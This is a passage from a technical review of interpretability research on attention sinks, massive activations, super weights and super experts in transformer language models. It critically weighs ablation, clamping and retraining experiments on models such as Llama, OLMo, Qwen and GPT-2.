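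Two different searches in Llama 2 7B found neuron 7890. Mao and colleagues started from the block's input and also found neuron 10411. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* starts from the lengths of the gate and up weights, and shows that neuron 7890 writes mainly to a few channels, including 2533. An and colleagues had already found massive activations in channel 2533 by their size. Such agreement is good evidence of where a circuit is, but it doesn't show how much each part matters.

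To test whether channel 894 affects the attention sink, Mao and colleagues overwrote only the first token's value in that channel, using ten sentences. They then measured the next layer's sink score, which is the average share of attention that the first token receives across all heads and positions. The score was 0.89 at the normal value of about 8.8 and stayed there for any value from −2.5 upward. At −7.5 and below, the score fell to about 0.46 and the massive activations disappeared.

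A standard ablation, which sets a part to zero, would therefore have found no effect. The other tokens' values in channel 894 were also close to zero, so the first token can become a sink without its unusual value there. Its other channels presumably push neuron 1417 in the same direction, and only a strongly negative value in channel 894 can outweigh them. The experiments support the claim that a large value in this channel is enough to produce massive activations and that a large value of the opposite sign can prevent them. This is weaker than Mao and colleagues' description of it as the channel that controls massive activations.

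The remaining score of 0.46 overstates how much of the sink survived. The average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always one, and the attention it gets from other early tokens, which have few other tokens to attend to. Perfectly even attention would still give a score of 0.29 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.18 in one of 20.

### Removing a single weight

Yu and colleagues introduced the term "super weight" for a single weight whose removal badly damages a model. To test for one, researchers set the weight to zero and measure the model's performance again. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports a replication on ten models. The damage appeared in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but removing the largest weights did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it.

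The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so size alone does not identify a super weight. The effect of a down-projection weight also depends on the value of the neuron it multiplies. A weight of 0.8 adds 800 to a channel when the neuron's value is 1,000, while a weight of 1.2 adds 0.6 when the value is 0.5. A search should therefore start from extreme activations and trace them to the weights.

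Pruning a weight that belongs to an outlier circuit may have little effect if other weights contribute to the same activation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mao and colleagues list three neurons with similar down-projection columns, all of which contribute to the massive activation. Removing one weight from one of them might leave enough of the activation for the sink to form. If pruning does no harm, the model may have no such circuit, the researchers may have removed the wrong weight, or the circuit may have redundant weights.

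### Removing three experts out of 6,144

Models with experts send each token to only a few of a layer's many feed-forward networks. This makes it possible to remove a complete source of massive activations while leaving most of the layer intact. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, recorded the largest down-projection output of every expert. They called an expert a super expert if it met three conditions:

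- Its largest output is above the 99.5th percentile of all experts.
- Its largest output is more than a tenth of the highest value in the model.
- It belongs to a layer where massive activations form.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts qualified, with outputs of 744, 540 and 430; the next largest was 63.5. The three are in layers 1, 2 and 3 and build up the massive activation in steps. Removing one of them eliminated its contribution, and removing all three eliminated the massive activations. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports the same three experts from an independent run of the rule on other text. They also qualified in a later version of the model that was trained further to follow instructions.

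The percentile in the rule works less well when a model has few experts. Mixtral 8x7B has only 256, and Su, Li and colleagues report a cutoff of 5,600, which is exactly the output of its one super expert. A strict reading of the rule would exclude that expert.

Removal also damaged the models' performance. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on a set of tasks. The tasks were harder for DeepSeek-R1 than for the other three models.

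| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70, 59.86 | 70.2, 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31, 10.75 | 60.3, 43.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84, 6.23 | 67.8, 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33, 5.18 | 75.6, 1.8 |

Removing randomly chosen experts had almost no effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity rose from 8.70 to 8.71. The damage therefore doesn't come from removing just any expert, but the control is again not matched for output size, because nearly all other experts have far smaller outputs. Su, Li and colleagues mention that some experts in the final layers also produce extreme outputs without contributing to the massive activations. Removing those would be a closer comparison.

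*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* describes a control for a different experiment, which prunes half of the experts according to how often the model uses them. If the model collapses, the researchers repeat the pruning but keep the super experts and remove the same number of other experts in their place, with the total share of use removed staying about the same. If the model then recovers, the collapse came from losing the super experts rather than from losing half of the experts.

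### Intervening in one layer

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* studies Qwen3-4B, where massive activations appear in layer 7. When the researchers removed that layer's feed-forward block, a massive activation still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. When they instead removed the normalization before the block, the activation was smaller but persisted throughout the network. Layer 7 is therefore important, but it is not the only source of the activation.

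Studies also disagree about where massive activations begin. The paper names layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, but Guo and colleagues found that the start marker's vector in this model was much longer than the others from layer 1 onward.

The main intervention weakens the sink without removing the massive activation from the residual stream. From layer 7 on, the researchers set some of the first token's channels to zero in the input to attention. They chose the channels with the largest learned normalization scale factors. Heat maps from one example show a weaker sink, but the paper does not report how much attention the first token lost.

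Masking 10% of the channels raised average accuracy on five tests slightly, from 64.4% to 64.9%, while masking all of them lowered it to 37.9%. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step questions, the model with 10% masked scored 64.63%, but the paper gives the unmasked model's accuracy as 64.15% in one table and 65.15% in another, so it is unclear whether the mask helped or hurt.

The researchers also compared three ways of choosing the channels. On PIQA, a test with two possible answers per question, the scores were:

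| Channels masked | PIQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3 |
| Largest scale factors | 81.0 |
| Random | 56.0 |
| Largest activations | 49.2 |

The random control here has the opposite flaw from the one in GPT-2. The best mask for PIQA covered half of the channels. If the random mask also covered half, it had a 50% chance of removing any given massive channel, so it partly tested the effect of removing massive activations. A better control would leave the massive channels intact and mask random channels with activations similar to those of the chosen channels.

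### Damage does not reveal a part's function

Performance can collapse when a part is removed even if that part did nothing essential. Su, Li and colleagues argue that removing super experts destroys the attention sinks, and that this explains much of the damage. At least two other explanations fit the same results. The experts may also process ordinary tokens in ways that matter. Or the later layers may fail because the first token, which nearly always had massive activations during training, now has a vector unlike any they have handled. Any unfamiliar vector might cause that failure, even if the layers could have learned to work without massive activations.

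The size of the damage also doesn't reliably show whether an intervention has removed the attention sink. Holding the massive channels fixed badly hurt all three of Li's models but ended the sink in only one. The apparent damage also depends on the test. Removing the super experts raised DeepSeek-R1's perplexity by 56%, from 3.33 to 5.18, while its score on a set of math problems fell from 97.6% to 4%. The same removal raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's perplexity almost sevenfold but lowered its average accuracy only from 70.2% to 55%. Perplexity alone would therefore suggest that Qwen3-30B-A3B was damaged more, although DeepSeek-R1's test score fell much further.

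Restoring a component's output after removing the component is more informative than removal alone. For example, researchers could remove the super experts and then add a fixed vector with the usual massive activations to the first token. If performance recovered, that would show that the model depended on the vector and not on the experts' other outputs. Swapping position signals in GPT-2 is close to this test because it moves the signal to another token instead of deleting it.

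### Which methods can test feedback

These interventions test whether one part of a trained circuit affects another within a single forward pass. Because the weights stay fixed, the interventions cannot show whether attention and value states reinforced each other during training. Ran-Milo and colleagues state this limit for GPT-2, and Mao and colleagues say their study does not explain why training selects a particular channel.

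| Method | Can it test feedback in training? |
|---|---|
| Thresholds and tracing in a finished model | No. They show only the end result. |
| Changing or removing parts of a finished model | No. The weights cannot respond to the change. |
| Measuring a series of checkpoints, as Guo and colleagues did with OLMo | Partly. It shows what changed first, but not what caused it. |
| Measuring gradients at one checkpoint | Partly. It shows the pressure on the weights at that moment. |
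| Changing one part and continuing the training | Yes, if the change affects only one side of the proposed loop at first. |
| Training new models with one side held fixed | Yes. |

The condition on continued training is hard to meet in Llama. Forcing channel 894 to a negative value weakens the sink, but it also removes the massive activation, which changes the first token's key and value in every later layer. If the value states then grew, it would be unclear whether the lower attention or the changed input caused this.

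GPT-2 allows a cleaner test. Queries only determine where a token attends, and the first token can attend only to itself. Setting the query bias to zero therefore leaves the first token's vectors, including its value states, unchanged in every layer, while attention on it falls from 0.563 to 0.251. Researchers could hold the bias at zero and resume training. If high attention keeps the value states small, they should begin to grow. Researchers would have to check that attention stays low, because training might rebuild the sink in another way.

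New training runs avoid this problem but have to be long enough. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, models with about a billion parameters were still forming sinks after 20 billion training tokens. At that point, 36% of heads gave the first position more than 0.3 of their attention with a start marker, compared with 10% without one. After 100 billion tokens, the figures were 77% with the marker and 80% without it. The marker mainly affected how early the sink formed, but a comparison that stopped at 20 billion tokens would have suggested a large, lasting effect.

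## Whether the feedback appears in large pre-trained models

If feedback between attention and value states shapes large models, attention on a sink token should rise during training while the token's value state shrinks. Both should then level off, and the attention scores from ordinary tokens to the sink should all be large and nearly equal. Guo and colleagues derived these predictions from the Bigram-Backcopy task and checked them on OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published weights from many points in training.

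### Thirty checkpoints of OLMo-7B

The checkpoints came every 500 steps up to step 10,000, then at steps 25,000 and 50,000, and then every 50,000 steps until about the end of training at step 449,000. At each checkpoint, Guo and colleagues ran the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and took measurements in layer 24. OLMo has no start-of-text marker, and its sinks were the first token and a period.

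The two sinks' combined share of attention, averaged over all heads, rose quickly early in training and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. The value norms of all tokens fell at first and then leveled off, but the sinks' norms declined between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and ended much lower than the others. The gap between the first token's score and the other tokens' scores also grew in that period. The attention share hardly reflects this because it was already close to its maximum. A sink's score must rise by 1.65 to increase its share from 0.95 to 0.99, regardless of how many other tokens there are.

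Guo and colleagues tested whether the scores on each sink were nearly equal by appending 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the finished model's prompt. They recorded the score that each appended token gave to every token in the prompt, across all heads of layer 24. Scores on the two sinks varied far less than scores on the other tokens.

The paper sums up its predictions and results as follows:

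| Prediction | Theory of the small task | Experiments on the small task | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink's score lead grows with the logarithm of training steps | Consistent | Consistent | Inconclusive |
| The sink's value norm falls steadily | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The sink's residual vector lengthens linearly | Inconclusive | Consistent | Consistent |
| Scores on the sink are nearly equal across tokens | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

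The evidence from large models is inconclusive on the only prediction about how fast attention should grow. In the theorem, the score grows as half the logarithm of time, so it should rise by about 1.15 between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Only four checkpoints cover that period, including those at both ends. They are enough to show that the score rose and the value norm fell, but not to distinguish logarithmic growth from other kinds of slowing growth. Guo and colleagues replaced a later checkpoint, at step 150,000, with the average of nearby checkpoints because its numbers were so unusual that they suspected a system failure. The replacement matters little here because it falls outside the period the prediction is tested on.

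The order of events fits only half of the loop well. Attention to the sinks was already high before their values fell to their lowest levels, so attention may have pushed the values down. The evidence for the other half, in which smaller values raise the attention score, is that the score kept rising as the values fell.

### How far one prompt and one layer can go

The prompt has only eight tokens, six words and two periods. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token and the first period would together receive about 0.45 of all attention. A share above 0.9 still clearly indicates a sink, but the rise from 0.45 is smaller than the rise would be in a long text.

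In an appendix, Guo and colleagues repeated the study on 128 Wikipedia passages, each cut to eight tokens, and found the same overall trends. For each head and passage, they counted the two tokens with the most attention as sinks, which partly guarantees that the sinks' combined share of attention is high. The value norms are more informative. Only the first token's norm became much smaller than the rest, while the others, including the second sink's, soon settled at a steady level. Either the second token was often not a real sink, or a token can attract a lot of attention without its value norm shrinking.

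The proposed feedback works inside a single head, so in heads whose sinks form early, the sink's value states should also shrink early. Averages over heads cannot show whether this happens, because they could look the same even if the timing in individual heads did not match. Guo and colleagues' checkpoints are public, so researchers could check the timing in each head without new training.

The test with 128 appended tokens is cleaner because the causal mask keeps the prompt's keys the same for all 128. Any variation within a head therefore comes from the queries, which evidently attend similarly to the sink but differently to the other tokens. Feedback would produce this similarity, but other mechanisms do too. In GPT-2, for example, the query bias contributes to it, whether or not feedback formed that circuit.

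### A head that works on code and rests on prose

The feedback account also assumes that a head's output helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Guo and colleagues found a clear example in Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16 (counting from zero). The head put most of its attention on the sink in samples of Wikipedia text but attended to other tokens in code from GitHub.

They then set the head's output to zero and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss rose significantly on GitHub code and hardly changed on Wikipedia text, so the attention pattern did reflect whether the head mattered. Head 28 in the same layer was instead more dormant on code than on Wikipedia, and head 20 was dormant on some inputs but showed no difference between the two sources.

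Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested dormancy on a larger scale. They scored every head in 14 models, set the outputs of the apparently inactive ones to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The heads they removed could differ for each input. For each method of choosing heads, the table shows the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

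| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token (%) | Chosen by the best other measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.42 | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

The best alternative measure was usually the size of a head's output relative to the outputs of other heads in its layer. High attention to the first token is therefore an unreliable sign that a head is doing nothing, especially in OLMo 2, the successor to the model in the checkpoint study.

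*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more favorable evidence. Removing heads with very high attention on the start marker had a negligible effect on MMLU accuracy in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. However, the paper defines a sink head partly by its near-zero sensitivity to removal, so a head with a strong sink and an important output would not qualify.

Another test removes only the sink's value from a head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) applied this test to heads that gave the first token more than 0.75 of their attention, and concluded that the value carried no useful information there. The paper calls this strong evidence that models deliberately learn to suppress the value. The result shows that these heads can work without the value, but an unused value could have become small for several reasons.

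### Two curves with one cause

Attention and value norms can change together during training even if neither affects the other. Suppose a head's value matrix maps one direction, s, to zero, and its key matrix gives s a high score. Directions perpendicular to s get ordinary values and a score of zero. Now let training in earlier layers turn the first token's vector toward s, while the head itself stays the same:

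| Angle between the token's vector and s | Sink's score, as a share of its maximum | Sink's value norm, relative to an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The attention score rises and the value state shrinks, much as in OLMo, but only because both depend on the same vector. The first token's residual vector in layer 24 of OLMo also grew throughout training, so such a shared cause is plausible.

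Pre-trained models provide some evidence for this feedback. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in DeepSeek-14B that become sinks only in the middle of the network. Up to layer 22, one group of these tokens had keys and values of about average size. After that layer, their keys and values were as small as the first token's, and their hidden vectors were very long and pointed in almost the same direction as that token's. So a change in a token's hidden vector can accompany both high attention and a small value within a single forward pass.

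Guo and colleagues found something similar in a small multilayer model of the Bigram-Backcopy task. When they set the output of its first layer to zero, the start token's vector lost its unusual length. In the next attention layer, the sink disappeared and the token's value norm returned to an ordinary level.

These results don't rule out feedback, which may have created the weights that respond to the sink's direction in this way. The OLMo checkpoints could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could multiply the first token's normalized vector from step 100,000 by the value matrices from step 10,000. If the resulting values were already small, the change in the vector would explain most of the decline. If they were of ordinary size, the value matrices must have changed, as the feedback account predicts.

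### What later training studies measured

No training study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the OLMo value-norm measurements in a newer model family. The closest studies track the gradients on the values instead of their norms.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* followed a model with the Pythia-410M architecture through training and found that the sink and the amplified value gradient developed in the same middle and late layers. By the end, the first token's value gradient was 25.4 times the average of the other tokens. In a version with a learned gate on the attention output, the gradient was only 5.7 times the average, and the first token's mean share of attention was 0.013 instead of 0.084. These results support the claim that sinks put strong training pressure on values, but they do not support the claim that this pressure shrinks the values.

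*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* confirms that sinks have small value norms in its models, which have 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. Its main measurements during training are of gradients, so they do not show when the norms became small.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared the OLMo 2 base model with versions from three later stages of fine-tuning. The distribution of the first token's value norms across heads hardly changed, and neither did the distribution of attention to the first token. This comparison tracks value norms over time in a newer model family, but it begins after pre-training, when both extremes should already have formed. If the attention score grows logarithmically, a short additional stage of training would hardly change it.

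The strong sinks of the first OLMo may not appear in OLMo 2 either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues identified the 15% of heads in the instruction-tuned version that attended most to the first token. On MMLU, the cutoff was an average attention of only 0.077, so the other 85% of heads fell below it. On PIQA, whose prompts contain no worked examples, the cutoff was 0.265. The layers with the most such heads were late on MMLU but early on PIQA. These figures count only the first token, so other sinks may have taken some of the attention. Even so, layer 24 and one eight-token prompt are limited evidence for claims about a whole model, let alone other model families.

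### Holding the value fixed

Gu and colleagues came close to testing feedback directly when they trained language models with an extra key in every head. The key belonged to no token, but every token could attend to it. Its score was trainable, but its value was a fixed vector whose length they chose in advance. This vector had a single nonzero coordinate in one set of runs and all coordinates equal in the other. The table shows the percentage of heads that gave the extra key, or the first token, more than 0.3 of their attention on average.

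| Length of the fixed value | Extra key, single coordinate | First token, single coordinate | Extra key, equal coordinates | First token, equal coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34 | 0.00 | 73.34 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 70.03 | 0.06 | 69.74 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 44.43 | 3.71 | 27.99 | 5.93 |
| 20 | 1.51 | 25.88 | 0.00 | 11.21 |

Fewer heads used the extra key as a sink when its fixed value was longer. Some heads used the first token instead, whose value was still free to shrink. The loss was between 3.71 and 3.73 in all runs, so a general failure of training can't explain the difference. This is good causal evidence that small values attract attention during training. It also goes further than the theorem about the Bigram-Backcopy task, in which a constant value of any size is harmless. The difference between the two sets of runs shows that the value's direction matters as well as its length.

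The experiment does not test the other half of the loop, because a fixed value cannot respond to attention. It also shows only the final state. Because the heads could always attend to the first token instead, a slight bias toward smaller values may have been enough to make them switch. Without that alternative, a head might have formed a strong sink on a token with a large value.

In a fuller test, researchers could rescale the first token's value state to a fixed length in every head, leaving its direction and the attention scores free to change. One run would hold the length at the average for ordinary tokens, another would hold it near zero from the start, and a third would leave it unconstrained. If small value states drive attention up, the first token's score lead should grow fastest in the near-zero run and slowest in the average-length run. If a common cause produces both the small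 value states and the high attention, the lead should grow at about the same rate in all three runs.

The rescaling should apply to the first token's value only when later tokens attend to that token. Otherwise a larger value would also change the first token's own residual vector, and any effect on attention could come from its altered keys in later layers. The researchers should also check for new sinks at periods or other tokens, as in the experiment with the extra key.

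In a matching experiment, researchers could cap the attention from each later token to the first token at, say, 0.2 in every head, let the first token's value state train freely, and measure how much it shrinks. If the feedback exists, the value state should shrink less than in normal training. If it shrank just as much, high attention would not be the cause.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* already includes models that could provide part of the answer. One of its V-scale runs left the values unchanged in the forward pass and weakened only the gradients on small ones. The gradient component along a value changes its length, and only about 26% of that component remains when the value's squared length is a tenth of the method's scale constant. The sinks largely survived in this run. If pressure from attention shrinks the sink's value, that value should be larger in this run than in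 the ordinary one. Researchers could check this by measuring value norms in the two models' saved checkpoints.

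## Whether sinks, small values and massive activations can occur apart

If attention sinks, small value states and massive activations sustain one another, weakening one of them should weaken the other two. A fair test must not give heads a new way to output nothing. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, for example, a gate on the attention output weakens sinks and massive activations together, but the gate also lets a head output nothing without a sink, so both may weaken without either depending on the other. More informative experiments keep ungated softmax attention and change something else, such as the normalization, the head size or the gradients.

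### Sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one kind of setting at a time. The paper reports training on 100 billion tokens, but its listed settings (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. Its sink ratio is the percentage of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention, averaged over all 64 positions. Evenly spread attention would give the first position 0.074.

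Four of the models differ only in their normalization:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| After each block, and before it only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |

Normalizing a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. With 4,096 channels and scale factors of one, no block can add more than 64 to any channel, so an activation of 520 would take at least nine blocks to build up. Adding this normalization cut the largest activation by 86% but lowered the sink ratio only from 46.0% to 44.7%. The paper reports no repeat runs, so that small drop may be noise.

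However, an activation of 520 may be large enough to have the same effect as one of 3,818. If the ordinary channels are as small as in Llama 2 7B, normalization already turns a token with a spike of about 100 into a nearly constant vector. The same could be true of the model whose largest activation is 92. The paper does not report the typical size of the other channels, so its results for these two models do not establish that sinks can occur without massive activations.

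DynamicTanh provides a better test because it passes each channel separately through a scaled tanh function, so a large channel can't shrink the others. Take a sink token with 153 in one channel, 90 in another and 0.2 in the rest. After ordinary normalization, the two large channels make up 99.5% of the vector's squared length. If DynamicTanh takes the tanh of half of each number, the two large channels become 1 and the others about 0.1, so the large ones make up less than 5%. A massive activation therefore can't make the sink's vector nearly constant, yet 61.0% of heads still had sinks with DynamicTanh. The first token was still the sink, through some other mechanism that Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not identify.

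They also conclude from the model whose largest activation is 92 that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But in that model the value matrices and feed-forward blocks receive the residual stream without normalization, so a massive activation would reach them at full size. Massive activations may have failed to develop during training because the lack of normalization made them harmful.

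### Activation size and sinks can move in opposite directions

Other settings changed the size of the activations without a matching change in the sinks. Removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also found that weight decay holds activations down, in a much smaller model with 51 million parameters. The lack of extra sinks is expected, because after normalization a spike of 12,275 gives the attention block almost the same input as one of 3,818.

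Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion had the opposite effect, raising the sink ratio to 63.3% and lowering the largest activation to 1,848. Sinks can therefore keep spreading to more heads while the largest activation shrinks.

By contrast, sinks and massive activations rose and fell together when the learning rate changed. As it increased from 0.000075 to 0.0006, the sink ratio rose from 18.6% to 51.5% and the largest activation from 1,447 to 3,773. At 0.0012, both fell. A model trained at a low learning rate has made less progress after the same number of tokens, which could keep both values low without any link between them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat the sink ratio as a sign of how well training is going, but their results include exceptions. When they kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, the sink ratio rose to 56.8% although perplexity worsened from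 10.1 to 10.7.

The design of the feed-forward block matters less for sinks than the outlier circuit in Llama might suggest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried three replacements for Llama's own design, called SwiGLU:

| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Two layers with the GELU function | 10.1 | 69.3 | 3,369 |
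| One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9 | 688 |
| None, with extra attention blocks instead | 10.8 | 73.9 | 637 |

The standard block had the largest activation and the lowest sink ratio. With linear or attention blocks, the activation built up gradually over several layers. The amplifier in Llama's feed-forward block therefore makes massive activations efficiently, but models can produce both massive activations and sinks without it.

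### Massive activations with few sinks

Testing the dependence in the other direction requires weakening sinks and checking whether the massive activations remain. Smaller heads weaken sinks, probably because they leave less room to separate the sink's key from the other keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also weakened sinks by leaving early positions out of the training loss, so the model learned only from predictions with a long context.

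| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 heads of dimension 128, loss at positions 1 to 4,096 (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| 32 heads of dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9 | 829 |
| 32 heads of dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1 | 291 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 1,205 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 42,365 |
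| Loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 7,193 |

With 32 heads per layer, shrinking the heads reduced both the sink ratio and the largest activation. It also reduced the total width of attention from 4,096 to 256, which made the model's predictions worse, so both may have fallen for a shared reason. With 512 small heads per layer, the total width stayed at 4,096, and the largest activation was still 1,205 at a sink ratio of 11.0%. But that model has 16,384 heads across its 32 layers, so about 1,800 of them have sinks, compared with about 470 of 1,024 in the standard model. The number of heads with sinks almost quadrupled even though their share fell, so there would still be plenty of sinks for a massive activation to support.

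The models trained only on late positions seem to separate massive activations from sinks more clearly. One had a largest activation of 42,365 and sinks in only 8.0% of heads. Another had sinks in only 1.2% of heads, but its largest activation was almost twice the standard model's.

These sink ratios warrant caution because they measure attention only from the first 64 tokens, and the loss excluded predictions at those positions. Tokens after position 1,024 might still attend strongly to the first token, which the ratios would miss. This matters for the gradient account, in which attention from later tokens makes the activation grow. The huge activations fit that account well if the late tokens have a sink. Otherwise, activations reached 42,365 without the attention that should have produced them under that account. Measuring attention at late positions in the same models would settle this.

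### Weaker gradients on the value path

Instead of changing the architecture broadly, *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* inserts one small step, V-scale, between the value matrix and the attention average. It replaces each value v with

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a positive number that each head learns. It starts at the typical squared length of a value. The step hardly changes values much longer than √C, but shrinks short ones and weakens the gradients that pass through them. Since sink tokens already have short values, V-scale mostly acts on them. The attention scores do not pass through this step.

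The researchers trained V-scale models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters on 10 to 26 billion tokens. Sinks were about as strong as in ordinary models, and slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's residual vector was clearly shorter, mainly because the feed-forward blocks added less to it. V-scale also directly reduces what attention adds, but this reduction was comparatively modest.

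A compression test with the 1-billion-parameter models supports the finding. With one fixed scale for all 8-bit activations in a layer, the ordinary model's perplexity rose from 22.8 to 33.6, because the scale had to cover rare extreme values. The V-scale model's perplexity rose only from 22.8 to 25.5. When each token had its own scale, both models stayed close to their original perplexity. So V-scale narrowed the range of the activations, and sinks can occur without the full range.

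What happened to the small values is unknown, because the paper shows value norms only for the ordinary models.

Even if the paper reported value norms for the V-scale models, they would need careful reading, because each token has one value before the scaling step and another after it. Suppose an ordinary token's value has length √C before the step and the sink's has half that length. After the step, their lengths are 0.5√C and 0.1√C, so the ratio between them rises from two to five. The sink's value before the step could therefore grow during training while the sink's contribution to the head's output stayed small.

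V-scale makes it easier for a head to output almost nothing, which may partly explain why sinks persisted so well. The version that changes only the gradients avoids this problem, and sinks largely persisted there too. In the full version, heads in later layers mostly learned a C below its initial setting, which weakens the effect on a value vector of a given length.

### Clamping a trained model

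These retraining results seem to conflict with Li's clamping experiment, in which holding three massive channels fixed removed the sink in Llama 3 8B but not in GPT-2 or Pythia-410m.

Li calls the effect on Llama "surgical", because other kinds of attention hardly changed. A comparison with perfectly even attention over the 128 tokens of each text suggests that the damage was much broader:

| Attention in Llama 3 8B | Before | After | If perfectly even |
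|---|---|---|---|
| To the first token | 0.675 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| To the token itself | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| To the previous token | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Entropy (how evenly attention is spread) | 1.37 | 3.84 | 3.88 |

After the intervention, attention was close to even by every measure. Each token's attention weights on itself and on the previous token fell slightly. Removing only the sink's score would have raised them, since softmax weights sum to one, so the scores of ordinary tokens must have changed too. The model's loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, worse than the 11.8 it would get by guessing evenly across its 128,256-token vocabulary. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the loss rose less, to 8.3 and 9.2.

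General damage could therefore explain part of the difference between the models, but probably not all of it. In Llama, the sink collapsed from layer 3 onward, before errors had many layers to build up. Sinks also failed to form in the same model after a much smaller change, when researchers removed only the first feed-forward block's output at the start-of-text marker. Li attributes the difference to architecture, but Llama 3 8B is also about 20 times larger than Pythia-410m, so a comparison of three models can't separate the effects of architecture and size.

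### Why clamping and retraining give different answers

Clamping massive activations tests whether a finished model's sink depends on them. The sink can depend on them even if retraining shows that a model can learn a sink without them.

Clamping the channels leaves the key and query matrices unchanged. In the Llama 2 7B example, setting a sink token's two spike channels to zero would raise its other channels after normalization from 0.004 to about 1, the same as for any other token. The key matrix would then produce an ordinary key, and the model couldn't learn a different one because it isn't retrained.

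A model trained from scratch can mark the first token in another way. Suppose this token's vector has ordinary content of size 0.17 in each channel, plus a fixed pattern that adds or subtracts 0.1 in every channel. No channel stands out, but the vector has a cosine of about 0.5 with the pattern, while an unrelated vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016. After normalization, the first token's component along the pattern is about 32, compared with about 1 for an ordinary token. The model can easily learn a key matrix that turns this difference into a high attention score.

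GPT-2 and Pythia may already use such a distributed signal, which would explain why their sinks survived clamping. The DynamicTanh model may use one too. To connect the two kinds of experiment, one could hold Llama's massive channels at zero and then resume training. If the sink returned while the activations stayed small, the model would have learned another way to produce it.

### The order of the extremes across layers

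In Li's three models, massive activations never appeared in a later layer than the sink, which fits a one-way effect within a forward pass. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* shows the order in more detail by tracing the late sinks in DeepSeek-14B to the feed-forward block in layer 22. That block adds a long vector in the first token's direction to the tokens that become sinks, and their keys and values shrink afterward.

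The length of that added vector also predicts the sink's strength. Relative to the first token's sink score, the new sink's score grew roughly with the logarithm of the length, and sinks with longer vectors lasted longer, from 2 to 22 layers. Normalization makes the effect of size level off only once the spike dominates the token's vector, so length can still matter before that point. A longer vector also takes more to cancel or outweigh, so later blocks need more layers to turn the token away from the sink direction. The researchers did not vary the length themselves, so this is a correlation.

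The first token in the same model shows that the length of a token's vector doesn't determine how much attention the token receives. Its sink score gradually fell and was lowest in the middle layers, around where the new sinks appeared, although its vector was still far longer than an ordinary token's.

### Making the sink's value larger

The experiments that suppress massive activations do not test the loop between attention and value states. For that, researchers would have to keep the sink's value from shrinking. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, came close with a model called ResFormer, which they designed to carry information about individual tokens to deeper layers. In its simplest form, the value of a token in layer n is

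v′ₙ = 0.5 v₁ + 0.5 vₙ

where v₁ is the token's value from the first layer and vₙ is the value that layer n would normally use. Softmax attention stays the same.

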